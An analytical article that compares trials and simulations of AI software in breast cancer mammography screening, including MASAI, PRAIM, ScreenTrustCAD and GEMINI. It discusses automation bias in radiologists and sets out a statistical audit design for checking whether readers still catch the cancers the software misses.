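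The three readings led to the detection of 115 cancers. An average radiologist flagged 88 of these and missed 27. A second radiologist caught 17 of the 27, bringing the total to 105, while the software would have caught 23, for a total of 111. The difference between 105 and 111 could be due to chance.

Part of the software's advantage comes from its threshold for flagging women. It sent 1,223 women to the consensus meeting, compared with 887 for the average radiologist. In ScreenTrustCAD, it also flagged more women than the average radiologist (5.5% against 4.3%). A second radiologist who flagged as many women might also have caught more of the cancers the first one missed.

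The software and the radiologists tended to find different types of cancer. The software alone found ten of the German cancers. Nine of these were invasive, all of a hormone-sensitive type that usually grows slowly. Four of them were lobular cancers, which often spread through the breast in thin strands without forming a clear mass. The software flagged 13 of the 14 purely lobular cancers, while an average radiologist flagged seven. It also did better on distorted tissue, flagging 33 of 36 cancers, while the average radiologist flagged 24. CAD had been weak on such distortions in CADET II.

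The software missed 13 cancers that a radiologist flagged. Four were triple-negative, a fast-growing type that lacks the three receptors many breast cancer drugs act on. The study included only 12 triple-negative cancers, and an average radiologist missed two of them, so the software may not be worse at detecting this type. But the figures suggest that when software replaces a radiologist, the extra cancers found and the cancers missed may not be equally dangerous, a difference that a simple count of cancers doesn't show.

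Eight of the software's 13 misses scored 9 out of 10, just below the threshold. In another case, the software gave the highest score to a woman with cancer in her left breast, but because of something in her right breast, so Lehnen and colleagues counted it as a miss.

In ScreenTrustCAD, the software missed nine of the 146 cancers that both radiologists flagged (6%) and nine of the 70 that only one radiologist flagged (13%). It did worse on the cancers that were harder for the radiologists, as one would expect, though a difference of this size could arise by chance about one time in ten. The consensus discussion may also have dismissed some cancers because the software had not flagged them, which would hide some of its misses.

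As in CADET II, all of these counts leave out cancers that every reading missed, so they don't measure how often a person finds what the software misses. The software in ScreenTrustCAD missed 23 of the 269 cancers found in the trial, and the first radiologist flagged 15 of those 23, or 65%. But if interval cancers were as common in Stockholm as in Norway, at about 1.7 per 1,000 women, about 94 more cancers followed the screening. If neither the first radiologist nor the software flagged any of these, the radiologist caught only 15 of the 117 cancers that the software missed, or 13%. If about 80% of the interval cancers were invisible at screening, as English reviewers have found, the radiologist caught 15 of the 42 visible cancers that the software missed, or 36%. The published results are compatible with all three percentages.

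Some evidence suggests that networks and radiologists use different parts of the image. ecancer's *Radiologists, AI systems show differences in breast-cancer screenings, new case study finds* (2022) describes research led by Taro Makino at New York University. For soft-tissue lesions (cancers that do not appear as calcifications), the radiologists relied mainly on brightness and shape. The networks used tiny details scattered across the image, mostly outside the areas the radiologists considered important.

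Karin Dembrower told Karolinska Institutet, in *More cases of breast cancer can be found* (2023), that AI and humans see images slightly differently and that this "creates a synergy". Krzysztof Geras, one of Makino's colleagues, was more cautious and said that researchers must understand and correct the difference before anyone can trust the software with such decisions. The scattered details could be real signs of cancer or patterns that happened to accompany cancer in the training images, such as traces of a particular X-ray machine.

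A radiologist and a neural network may rely on different real signs of cancer and still miss the same tumours. A small tumour, for example, may leave too little trace of any kind for either to detect. Counts of the cancers each one found are therefore better evidence of overlap than studies of which parts of the image each one uses.

### Why simulations are weaker evidence

Most studies of this arrangement are simulations. The investigators run the software on old mammograms, combine its result with the first reader's recorded decision, and work out which women the pair would have recalled. This lets them study very large groups without affecting anyone's care. However, no clinic examined the women whom only the software flagged, so the investigators cannot know whether an early cancer was there to find. They also have to assume what arbitrators would have decided.

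*Breast cancer screening with digital breast tomosynthesis* (Dahlblom, Dustler and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both problems. The study simulated replacing the second reader with software for 14,772 Swedish women. The software flagged 424 examinations that had never gone to a consensus discussion. Dahlblom and colleagues assumed that women would have been recalled after such a discussion if their scores were in the top 2% of the whole study population. This rule produced 120 recalls, all counted as false alarms because none involved a known cancer. One radiologist and the software found 120 cancers in the simulation, compared with 127 for two radiologists.

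In ScreenTrustCAD, where a clinic examined the women who were recalled, about 1% of the flags raised only by the software led to a cancer diagnosis. At that rate, the 424 flags would have led to about four more detected cancers, erasing more than half of the pair's deficit. The comparison is rough because the Swedish simulation used tomosynthesis and different software.

A Norwegian simulation of 122,969 examinations, *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, had a similar result. A radiologist and the software together would have found 5.9 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.1 in the original double reading. The recall rate would have fallen from 3.2% to 2.7%, even though the share of examinations sent to consensus would have risen from 8.8% to 10.4%.

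Simulations can also overestimate the software's performance. If investigators assume that arbitrators accept every correct flag, they will credit the software with cancers that real arbitrators would have dismissed, as the London study shows. The net bias depends on the assumptions, which differ between simulations.

Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled the studies that used software as a separate reader. Detection was 2% lower than with two people (95% confidence interval from 8% lower to 5% higher), and the recall rate was 12% higher (from 10% lower to 39% higher). ScreenTrustCAD was the only prospective study among them. Pooling many simulations narrows the confidence interval but cannot remove an error they share, so the modest gain in detection in ScreenTrustCAD deserves more weight than the small average loss.

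### Live use and the work it saves

Capio Sankt Göran has screened with one radiologist and the software since June 2023, according to Karolinska Institutet. A hospital that stops using a second radiologist can no longer count the cancers that only that radiologist would have found. It has to compare its results with those of earlier years or have a second person read a sample of the examinations.

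A common alternative is to keep both human readers and add the software as a third. The GEMINI study in Aberdeen evaluated software in live screening between February and October 2023. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, routine screening found 106 cancers among 10,889 women, and the software's support led to the diagnosis of another 11. Lehnen and colleagues also describe a prospective study by Ng and colleagues in which one radiologist reviewed the examinations that only the software had flagged, and detection rose by 7%.

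These gains are close to the 8% that ScreenTrustCAD found with three readers and the 9.5% in the German study. They show what software can add to two human readers, but not whether it can replace one of them. Adding a third reading also creates work. In the German study, it led to 149 more recalls and found ten more cancers.

The software did not read every examination in GEMINI. A coding error that ended computer sessions after 30 minutes without activity kept the images of 4,992 women, or 29%, from reaching it. The software could not read 10.4% of the examinations it did receive because they were not of a type it accepts. In the London study, the share was 8.7%, including examinations of women with breast implants and examinations with more or fewer than four images. A programme that replaces its second reader with software still needs two human readers for these women and a way to detect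 examinations the software has not read.

Replacing a reader halves the number of human readings but increases arbitration. In ScreenTrustCAD, the change would save 100,000 readings for every 100,000 women and add about 1,560 consensus discussions. At one London centre, where only disagreements go to arbitration, the share of examinations needing arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4%. At the other, which also arbitrates when both readers want a recall, it rose from 11.3% to 13.8%. Warren and colleagues assumed that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading and estimated that the two centres would save 36% and 44% of their reading time.

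However, Hovda and colleagues calculate that reading mammograms takes up only 9% of radiologists' working time at Norwegian breast centres, or 6.5 full-time positions nationally. Replacing one reader with software would save about 3.3 of these positions. If the share of examinations needing consensus rose from 7.2% to 10%, the extra discussions would take up 1.2 positions. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take up 4.6, more than the software would save. Recall rates did not rise in ScreenTrustCAD or the London study, but this depended on arbitrators dismissing most of the software's flags.

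## Letting software decide how many people read

When software replaces the second reader, one person reads each woman's mammogram. Under triage, the software scores the mammogram first, and the score determines how many people read it. The aim is to spend readers' time on the mammograms most likely to show cancer.

### Forms of triage

Sossavi and colleagues found several versions in their review. They differ mainly in whether the software can settle a case without a reader.

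| Version | Low scores | Middle scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | One reader | One reader | Two readers |
| Gatekeeping | No reader | One or two readers | One or two readers |
| Decision referral | No reader | One or two readers | Recall without a reader |

The best-tested version is the allocation used in MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish randomised trial. The Transpara software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One reader looked at examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two readers looked at those that scored 10. Readers saw the software's marks only on examinations that scored 8 or higher. For the highest-scoring 1% of examinations, the readers recalled the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

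About nine in ten examinations scored below 10, so the average number of readings per examination was 1.1 instead of 2. That is a 45% reduction, close to the 44% the trial reported.

The saving has an obvious drawback for a woman whose cancer gets a low score. Only one person reads her mammogram, and that person can tell from the single reading and the lack of marks that the score was low. In ordinary double reading, two people would have read it without that reassurance.

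### The MASAI trial

Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to triage or to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the first analysis, of 80,033 women, triage found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and double reading found 5.1. Sánchez notes that the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). In the full trial the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, an increase of 29% with triage, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

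The main result took longer because the team had to wait two years for interval cancers to appear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports it for all but 19 of the women. The counts of cancers found at screening come from Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

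| | Triage with software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers that were invasive | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers other than luminal A, a slow-growing type | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
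| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The triage group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was 0.65 to 1.18, consistent with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to almost a fifth more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

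The trial tested for non-inferiority. The team decided in advance that triage would pass if the data ruled out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The data ruled out a rise of more than 18%, so triage passed narrowly. Triage is therefore unlikely to be much worse than double reading on this measure, and it requires little more than half the reading, but it has not yet been shown to prevent interval cancers.

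Some reports went further. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* lists 16% fewer invasive interval cancers, 21% fewer large ones and 27% fewer aggressive ones. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive only. Even the largest difference, 43 aggressive cancers against 59, would arise by chance about one time in seven if the two arrangements were equally good.

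### Where the extra cancers came from

The rise in sensitivity was significant (p = 0.031), but part of it depends on how sensitivity is calculated. After two years, MASAI had counted 420 cancers with triage and 355 with double reading, although two randomly assigned groups of almost equal size should contain about the same number. Triage found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed.

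That leaves 65 extra cancers. Some are probably due to chance, others would have gone unnoticed until the next routine screen or later, and some may be overdiagnosed. All 65 count as detected in the triage group, but similar cancers in the double-reading group don't count as missed because nobody has diagnosed them yet. Without the 65, the sensitivity of triage would be 273 out of 355, or 77%, about three points above double reading instead of seven.

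*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This is more encouraging than a rise in ductal carcinoma in situ would have been, but we would also expect small tumours that have not spread if some of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. Lång's team plans to look at the next screening round, which should help to settle this. If triage mostly found cancers early, readers should find fewer in the triage group in that round.

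The gain in sensitivity was not equal for all cancers. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that in women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% with triage and 60% without. For ductal carcinoma in situ, sensitivity was no higher with triage (90.7%) than with double reading (91.8%). Sensitivity is of little use for comparing the two methods on in situ cancers, because these seldom cause symptoms and so seldom turn up as interval cancers, whichever way a programme reads its mammograms.

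### Cancers with low scores

The most useful figures for judging whether people catch what the software misses would be the number of cancers in each group that scored below 10 and the number of those that readers found. Lång said in January 2026 that her team was still working on this, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The researchers are running the same software on the double-reading group's mammograms, which will let them compare how two readers without the software and one reader after triage did on low-scoring examinations.

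Lång said the purpose was to test whether the software reduces false alarms at low scores and missed cancers at high scores. The same comparison would also show whether readers miss more cancers at low scores. Her team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible in retrospect.

In the meantime, Norwegian data give a rough idea of the numbers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* covers the version of Transpara that MASAI used. That version gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers. The table applies those percentages to MASAI's double-reading group.

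| | Found by two readers | Interval cancers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 10 | 228 | 42 | 270 |
| Score below 10 | 34 | 51 | 85 |
| Total | 262 | 93 | 355 |

If the Norwegian shares hold in Sweden, triage would have given a single reader about 34 cancers that two readers can find. If she found 80% of them, she would miss about seven. But the software would also have given its top score to 42 cancers that two readers had passed as normal. Some of these would have had no visible sign, and the software might have marked the wrong place on others, but readers would need to act on only about seven of the 42 to make up for those missed.

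The table also shows how rarely the low-scoring mammograms contain a detectable cancer. In ordinary double reading in Sweden, about one examination in 200 has one. Among those scoring below 10, which one person reads, the rate would be about one in 1,400. Among those that two people read, it is about one in 23. Readers seem to miss more cancers when cancer is rarer, as the experiment by Evans and colleagues suggested, so the single reader may do worse on the low-scoring examinations even if she ignores the score.

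A programme can use triage without showing the first reader the software's score. In the version simulated in Aberdeen's GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the first reader decides before anyone sees the software's result. If neither she nor the software flags the mammogram, the woman gets a normal result. Otherwise, a second person reads it as usual. At one threshold, this would have cut readings by 37% and recalls by 12% without missing any of the 106 cancers that double reading had found. The reduction in readings is a little smaller than MASAI's, but the first reader does not know which mammograms have low scores. She does know that there may be no second reader, and the simulation could not capture any effect of that on how she reads.

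### PRAIM and the normal label

In PRAIM, the German study described earlier, radiologists had two kinds of help from software made by Vara. A label in the worklist marked more than half of all examinations as normal. A second feature, the safety net, applied only to the most suspicious 1.5%. Radiologists read these examinations without help, and if they judged one normal, an alert showed them the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

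Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077 of them. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all the cancers found in the group with software. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* says that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is true only of cancers where the other radiologist also found nothing suspicious, because one suspicious reading was enough to send an examination to a consensus conference.

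In PRAIM, which was not randomised, the 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer or their ordinary one. An examination counted as read with software if at least one of its two readers had used Vara's viewer. Some radiologists read the examinations labelled normal in Vara's viewer, where they could read them in quick succession, then switched to the ordinary viewer for the rest. The ordinary viewer had better zoom, and marks made in it were easier to show to colleagues at the consensus conference. As a result, the group without software contained more of the suspicious examinations.

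The investigators learned of this habit while the study was running and changed their analysis. For each examination, they estimated the chance that someone would read it with the software, given the pair of readers and the label. They then gave most weight to examinations for which that chance was close to even, which made a large difference to the results.

| Per 1,000 women | With software | Without software | Difference |
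|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% |
| Women recalled, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The adjustment therefore accounts for more than half of the gain in detection and for the finding that recalls did not rise. The method of adjustment gave unbiased results in a simulation of the problem, and other methods gave similar answers. But it used only the two-way label, not the underlying score. Among the examinations without the normal label, 3.7% in the group with software were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net, compared with 3.3% in the other group. The group with software may therefore have had slightly more cancers to find, although differences between the readers could also explain the difference in percentages.

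Most of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, which accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ rose by 68%. Detection of invasive cancer rose by 8%, which could have been due to chance. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, so it can't show whether the extra detections benefited the women.

### What readers did with the normal label

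PRAIM includes a count of the cancers that readers found among examinations the software classified as normal, which MASAI has not yet published. The software scored every examination, including those that radiologists read in their ordinary viewer.

| Examinations labelled normal | Read with software | Read without software |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to consensus | 5.2% | 5.1% |
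| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Readers with the software found cancer in these women little more than half as often as the other group. They found 20 cancers, but would have found about 36 at the other group's rate. This would be expected if the label made radiologists search less carefully. They also read these examinations faster, taking a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for examinations that had neither a label nor an alert.

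The evidence is weak, though. The difference is of borderline statistical significance. Readers with the software also sent the same share of these examinations to consensus and recalled slightly more of the women, so the label does not seem to have made them less suspicious in general. The examinations were also not randomly assigned to the two groups. A radiologist who saw something odd on a mammogram labelled normal had a reason to open it in the ordinary viewer, which would have moved cancers into the group without software. Even if the label did cause the whole shortfall, the 16 lost cancers are few compared with the 204 found after an accepted alert.

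The investigators write that the label "may exploit automation bias", because radiologists may be less likely to recall a healthy woman whose examination carries it. If so, they will also be less likely to recall a woman whose cancer the software has missed.

### The Danish experience

Denmark's Capital Region uses software routinely. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* compares Danish results before and after its introduction.

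| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| False alarms | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.6% | 33.6% |
| Share of tumours up to 1 cm | 36.6% | 44.9% |

Readers had a third less work. An earlier simulation on 114,421 examinations from the same region predicted a similar fall in recalls but no gain in detection (6.8 cancers per 1,000 with triage, 6.9 without). Like other simulations, it could not include cancers that readers would find only with the software's help.

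Cancer detection can change substantially from one period to another without help from software. In Aberdeen, ordinary double reading found 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in one study and 9.7 in the later GEMINI study, while the recall rate fell from 5.0% to 4.5%. The 21% rise in detection was larger than Denmark's 17%, and the figures for both periods exclude cancers found with software. The GEMINI team suggests that the rise may be due to ordinary variation, screening delayed by the pandemic, or readers knowing they were in a study. The Danish results are encouraging mainly because they agree with MASAI's.

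### Mammograms that nobody reads

In PRAIM, two people read each of the 154,891 examinations labelled normal. They found 20 cancers in about 310,000 readings, or one per 15,500 or so. They recalled 1,905 women, about 95 for each cancer found, compared with seven per cancer in the whole group.

The investigators calculated what would have happened if nobody had read these examinations and every woman had received a normal result. Compared with screening without software, detection would still have been 16.7% higher, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower, instead of 2.5%. Reading would have fallen by 57%. These figures give little support for having two people read such examinations, and only slightly more for having one person read them.

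But the calculation counts only the cancers that readers found. Some interval cancers that later appear in women whose mammograms the software labelled normal may have been visible to a more careful reader. A programme that stops reading these mammograms would also lose its only early sign that the software had started labelling cancers as normal.

A Spanish trial of 31,301 women, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba, tested a strategy in which software alone passed examinations with a low score and two radiologists with software support read the rest. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the strategy cut the radiologists' work by 64%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer. The gain in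 detection was confined to ordinary mammography; with tomosynthesis, detection and recalls changed little.

Standard double reading ran in parallel on the same women, according to the abstract on cancer.fr, so every woman had a human reader. This protected the participants and let the trial count the cancers that the software cleared but the radiologists flagged. That number cannot be inferred from the overall rise in detection, because the radiologists had help with the remaining third of examinations, and extra cancers found there could offset cancers missed in those with low scores.

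The simulations that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed isolate the cancers lost to gatekeeping, because the simulated software can only remove examinations and so cannot raise detection. In Dahlblom and colleagues' study, leaving out roughly the lower-scoring half of the examinations would have missed six of 127 cancers and lowered the recall rate from 3.6% to 2.8%. Pooled across all forms of triage, detection was about the same as with double reading (2% higher, with a confidence interval from 2% lower to 7% higher), and recalls were 11% lower.

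### Better results and greater dependence

MASAI, PRAIM and the Danish programme all changed several things at once. In MASAI, most women had one reader instead of two. Readers also saw the software's marks on the most suspicious examinations, knew roughly how it had rated the others, and were instructed to recall nearly every woman in the top 1%. The trial measured the combined effect of these changes.

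As with the German detection rates, a good overall result could hide greater dependence on the software. An estimated 34 findable cancers were in mammograms that scored below 10. The single readers in MASAI may have searched those mammograms as well as two people would have, with all 76 extra cancers coming from examinations with the top score. But the published totals would be the same if the readers had trusted the software and missed 17 of the 34, while examinations with the top score yielded 93 extra cancers.

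The trialists have a good answer, that screening should be judged by outcomes for women. Lång told Bloomberg, in a story The Straits Times ran as *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, that interval cancers are "a very good measure on how effective the screening method is". The measure includes any missed cancer that comes to light before the next screen, whether the software missed it, the reader missed it, or the software led the reader to miss it. If one reader influenced by good software misses no more cancers than two readers do, women have lost nothing. The Copenhagen records also showed that the two readers were never close to independent.

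This answer is hard to fault in principle for the conditions of the trial, but the small amount of outcome evidence so far weakens it. MASAI is the only randomised trial with results on interval cancers, and they do not rule out a small harm. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* notes that there is no direct evidence of an effect on survival. Hannah Milch, a radiologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who co-wrote a review of software and interval cancers, says the field still needs prospective evidence that patients' outcomes change, according to Green Prophet's *AI is finding cancer tumors faster* (2026).

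### Other software, machines and populations

Sceptics reply that the result depends on the conditions of the trial. Ignacio Miranda Gómez of the Teknon Medical Center in Barcelona notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that MASAI used one program and one type of mammography machine in one country, with radiologists of moderate to high experience. Kalyan Sivasailam, who founded an Indian company that sells radiology software, told the news agency PTI that the result would be hard to reproduce in India, where equipment is fragmented and image quality varies widely.

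A reader's dependence on the software's scores matters even if it did no harm in the trial. Suppose screening finds 90 cancers in 10,000 women, and 87% of them, about 78, get the top score. A new X-ray machine then changes how the images look, and the share falls to 77%, so nine more cancers go to a single reader. The programme misses about two of them if she reads independently and finds 80%, but four or five if she has learned that low scores mean normal mammograms and finds only half. MASAI cannot show which case is closer to the truth, because neither the software nor the machines got worse during the trial.

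Such a shift occurred when researchers installed Google's software at 12 British sites. Its scores were distributed differently from those in the earlier tests, and the thresholds had to be reset, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. In Aberdeen, the software used in GEMINI flagged 14.6% of examinations, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same centre. An update to the mammography machines' software may have caused the increase. The manufacturer had advised recalibrating before the study, but there was no time. The centre then put off further changes to its machines until the study ended, which an ordinary programme could not do for long.

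Updates that improve the software can matter too. The Norwegian comparison found that a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share did not improve for interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). The update therefore helped with cancers that two people were already finding, much as Strigini and colleagues' hypothetical program improved only on easy cancers. Under MASAI's rules, it would halve the number of findable cancers left to a single reader. It would also make low scores more trustworthy, which would give the single reader less reason to look hard.

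Frequent software updates make it difficult to answer the sceptics with more trials of the same kind. Vara updated its product ten times during PRAIM's 20 months and changed the underlying models three times. Counting interval cancers takes at least two years, so by the time a trial has shown that one version is safe, programmes will probably be using another.

A larger trial has begun anyway. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announces a study of nearly 700,000 women at 30 British sites to test whether most mammograms need only one human reader. A specialist will still read every mammogram. Recruitment started in November 2026, as CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported, and will take three years. If half the women have ordinary double reading, about 1,050 of them should develop interval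 cancers within three years of screening; MASAI's double-reading group had 93 such cases. That would give the trial roughly a four-in-five chance of confirming a 12% reduction, if it is real. The full count of interval cancers will not be ready before late 2032.

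## Choosing a reading arrangement and checking it in use

A programme in which two people read every mammogram can keep both readers or use software to do the second reader's work in one of three ways. The table compares these four arrangements but excludes the extra work of arbitration.

| | What each person sees, and when | Dependence that remains | Human readings per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
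| Two people | Each sees the images. The second also sees the first one's decision, unless the programme blinds her. | Shared difficulty, plus the first reader's influence if the second is not blinded | 2,000 |
| One person with prompts | She sees the prompts while she reads, or after a provisional decision. | Shared difficulty, plus the software's influence on every reading | 1,000 |
| A person and separate software | The reader decides without the output. Arbitrators see it afterwards. | Shared difficulty, plus the software's influence on arbitration | 1,000, but more arbitration |
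| Triage with prompts | The reader can tell before she starts whether the score is low. She sees marks only at higher scores. | Shared difficulty, plus the software's influence, especially at low scores, where nobody else reads | About 1,100 |

A programme with enough readers for double reading has little reason to drop the second reader. It can keep both and add software, which was associated with higher cancer detection in PRAIM and GEMINI but does not reduce the workload.

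A programme that is short of readers has a harder choice. Triage has the better evidence on outcomes, because MASAI is the only randomised trial to have counted interval cancers. It found no clear difference between triage and double reading. In ScreenTrustCAD, using software as an independent second reader found 4% more cancers than using a second radiologist, but the trial could not compare interval cancers. Single reading with the older prompts matched double reading in CADET II, but the larger American studies found no benefit from the prompts, so this arrangement is hard to recommend now.

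However, separate software is the easiest of the three arrangements to check. Every examination produces a human decision that the software's output could not have influenced, so the programme can always see how well its readers do on the cancers the software misses. Under triage, no such decision exists unless the programme deliberately collects it. A programme that chooses triage for its better results should plan the audit before triage begins.

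### The audit, step by step

The audit compares how often readers find the software's misses when they can see its output and when they can't.

1. Store the software's score, marks, version and threshold for every examination, and list the examinations it failed to read.
2. Have the reader record her decision, and the position of anything suspicious, before the workstation displays the output. Lock that record.
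3. Record every change she makes after seeing the output.
4. In a random sample of reading sessions, withhold the output from the reader altogether.
5. As cancers come to light, at screening or later, compare their positions with the stored marks and list the software misses.
6. Ask reviewers who do not know which sessions had the output to sort these misses by difficulty.
7. Within each class of difficulty, compare the share that readers found with the output and without it.
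8. Repeat the comparison after each software update.

The position matters because a reader may recall a woman with cancer for a harmless feature elsewhere, as some did in the British 50-reader trial.

A reader who expects to see the software's output may search less carefully, so the locked decision in step 2 is not a true unaided reading. The programme can detect this effect only through sessions in which the reader never sees the output. Women whose mammograms are read in those sessions can still have the software's help, because the programme can send the software's flags to arbitration, as it would with separate software. Under triage, the programme must also hide from the first reader which examinations will get a second reading.

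Readers should not choose the sessions themselves, or the two groups of examinations will not be comparable, as happened in PRAIM.

### Why the audit has to wait for interval cancers

When one person reads with software, the reader has almost always found any cancer that screening detects but the software misses. If the audit counted only cancers found at screening, her sensitivity for cancers the software missed would therefore be near 100%, however carelessly she read. Cancers that she and the software both missed appear only later, as interval cancers or at the next routine screen.

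A programme can get an earlier warning by tracking how many cancers readers find per 10,000 examinations that the software passed as normal. If the programme randomly assigned reading sessions to show or hide the software's output, both groups should contain about the same number of cancers that the software missed. A lower detection rate with the output visible would then suggest that readers are missing more of these cancers. PRAIM reported this detection rate, but not for randomly assigned groups.

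### Why the audit sorts cancers by difficulty

Suppose the software misses 100 cancers, of which 60 are fairly easy for a person to find and 40 are hard. A reader finds 70% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, or 50 in all. An update then cuts the number of easy cancers the software misses from 60 to 20. The reader works exactly as before and finds 14 of the 20 easy cancers and 8 of the 40 hard ones. Her sensitivity on software misses has fallen from 50% to 37%, although neither she nor the programme has become worse.

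If the audit didn't group cancers by difficulty, the reader would appear to have become less vigilant. Grouping them would show that her sensitivity is still 70% for easy cancers and 20% for hard ones. An audit without these groups could also fail to detect a real loss of vigilance, if an update makes the software miss more easy cancers while readers become less careful.

An audit could sort all the cancers the software missed into the categories that English reviewers use for interval cancers (no sign, subtle changes or obvious changes). The category must not depend on whether the audited reader found the cancer. Reviewers tend to find a cancer easier to see when they know where it was, so the programme should mix mammograms from healthy women into the set they review.

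### How each failure would show in the records

| Failure | Sign in the records |
|---|---|
| Readers dismiss cancers because the software found nothing | They withdraw suspicions after seeing the output, and cancers later appear in those places |
| Readers search less because they expect the output | Their locked first decisions catch fewer software misses than decisions in sessions without the output |
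| The same cancers are hard for people and software | Readers catch few software misses, whether or not they see the output |
| Arbitrators dismiss correct flags | Cancers appear where the software had placed a mark, in women whom arbitration sent home |
| The software gets worse, or a new X-ray machine changes the images | The distribution of scores shifts within days or weeks, and the share of cancers with low scores later rises |
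| Some examinations never reach the software | There are fewer scores than examinations |

Most withdrawals of suspicion in the Swedish experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues were correct, so withdrawing a suspicion is not in itself a fault. An audit has to count both the correct and the incorrect withdrawals.

### How many examinations the audit needs

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 7 cancers per 1,000 women screened and that the software misses 1 in 10 of these cancers. Among 100,000 women screened, there would be 700 cancers, and the software would miss 70.

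Suppose also that readers find 50% of these misses without the output and 40% with it. The audit should have an 80% chance (its power) of detecting this fall at the 5% significance level. The number of software misses needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle bracket measures how much the two percentages vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference between them.

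At 70 software misses per 100,000 screens, it would take about 550,000 screens in each group to reach 384 misses, or 1.1 million screens altogether. England carries out around 2.1 million screens a year, according to NHS England, so it would need about half a year. Norway carried out 247,122 in 2024, according to Hovda and colleagues, so it would need more than four years.

The requirement depends heavily on how large a fall the programme wants to detect.

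| Sensitivity falls from 50% to | Software misses per group | Screens per group |
|---|---|---|
| 27.5% | 70 | 100,000 |
| 40% | 384 | 550,000 |
| 45% | 1,560 | 2.2 million |
| 47.7% | 7,400 | 10.6 million |

The top row uses the same proportional fall as the experiment by Taib and colleagues. A medium-sized programme could detect a loss that large within a year or two of screening, plus the wait for interval cancers. The bottom row uses the 2.3-point fall from the 50-reader trial of CAD, which even England's programme would need ten years of screening to detect. The figures assume decisions are independent. In practice, a few readers make many of the decisions, so the true requirements are higher.

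The assumption that software misses only 1 cancer in 10 is probably too favourable once interval cancers are counted. In the earlier example of a deep-learning reader, the software missed 37 cancers per 10,000 women, and a reader working alone might find 28% of them. Detecting a fall of a fifth in that share, to 22.4%, would then take about 940 misses, or 254,000 screens, in each group. Readers find a smaller share of these misses because many show no visible sign, but the misses are so much more common that the audit needs less than half as many screens as under the 1-in-10 assumption.

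A programme that still has two readers can run the audit with fewer screens. In each session, it can show the software's output to one reader, chosen at random, and withhold it from the other, so that each cancer the software misses is read both with and without the output. Suppose that both readers find 30% of these cancers, only the reader without the output finds another 20%, and only the reader with it finds another 10%. Detection falls from 50% without the output to 40% with it, as before, but the audit now needs only 233 software misses, or about 330,000 screens in total instead of 1.1 million. The best time for the audit is therefore before the programme gives up its second reader.

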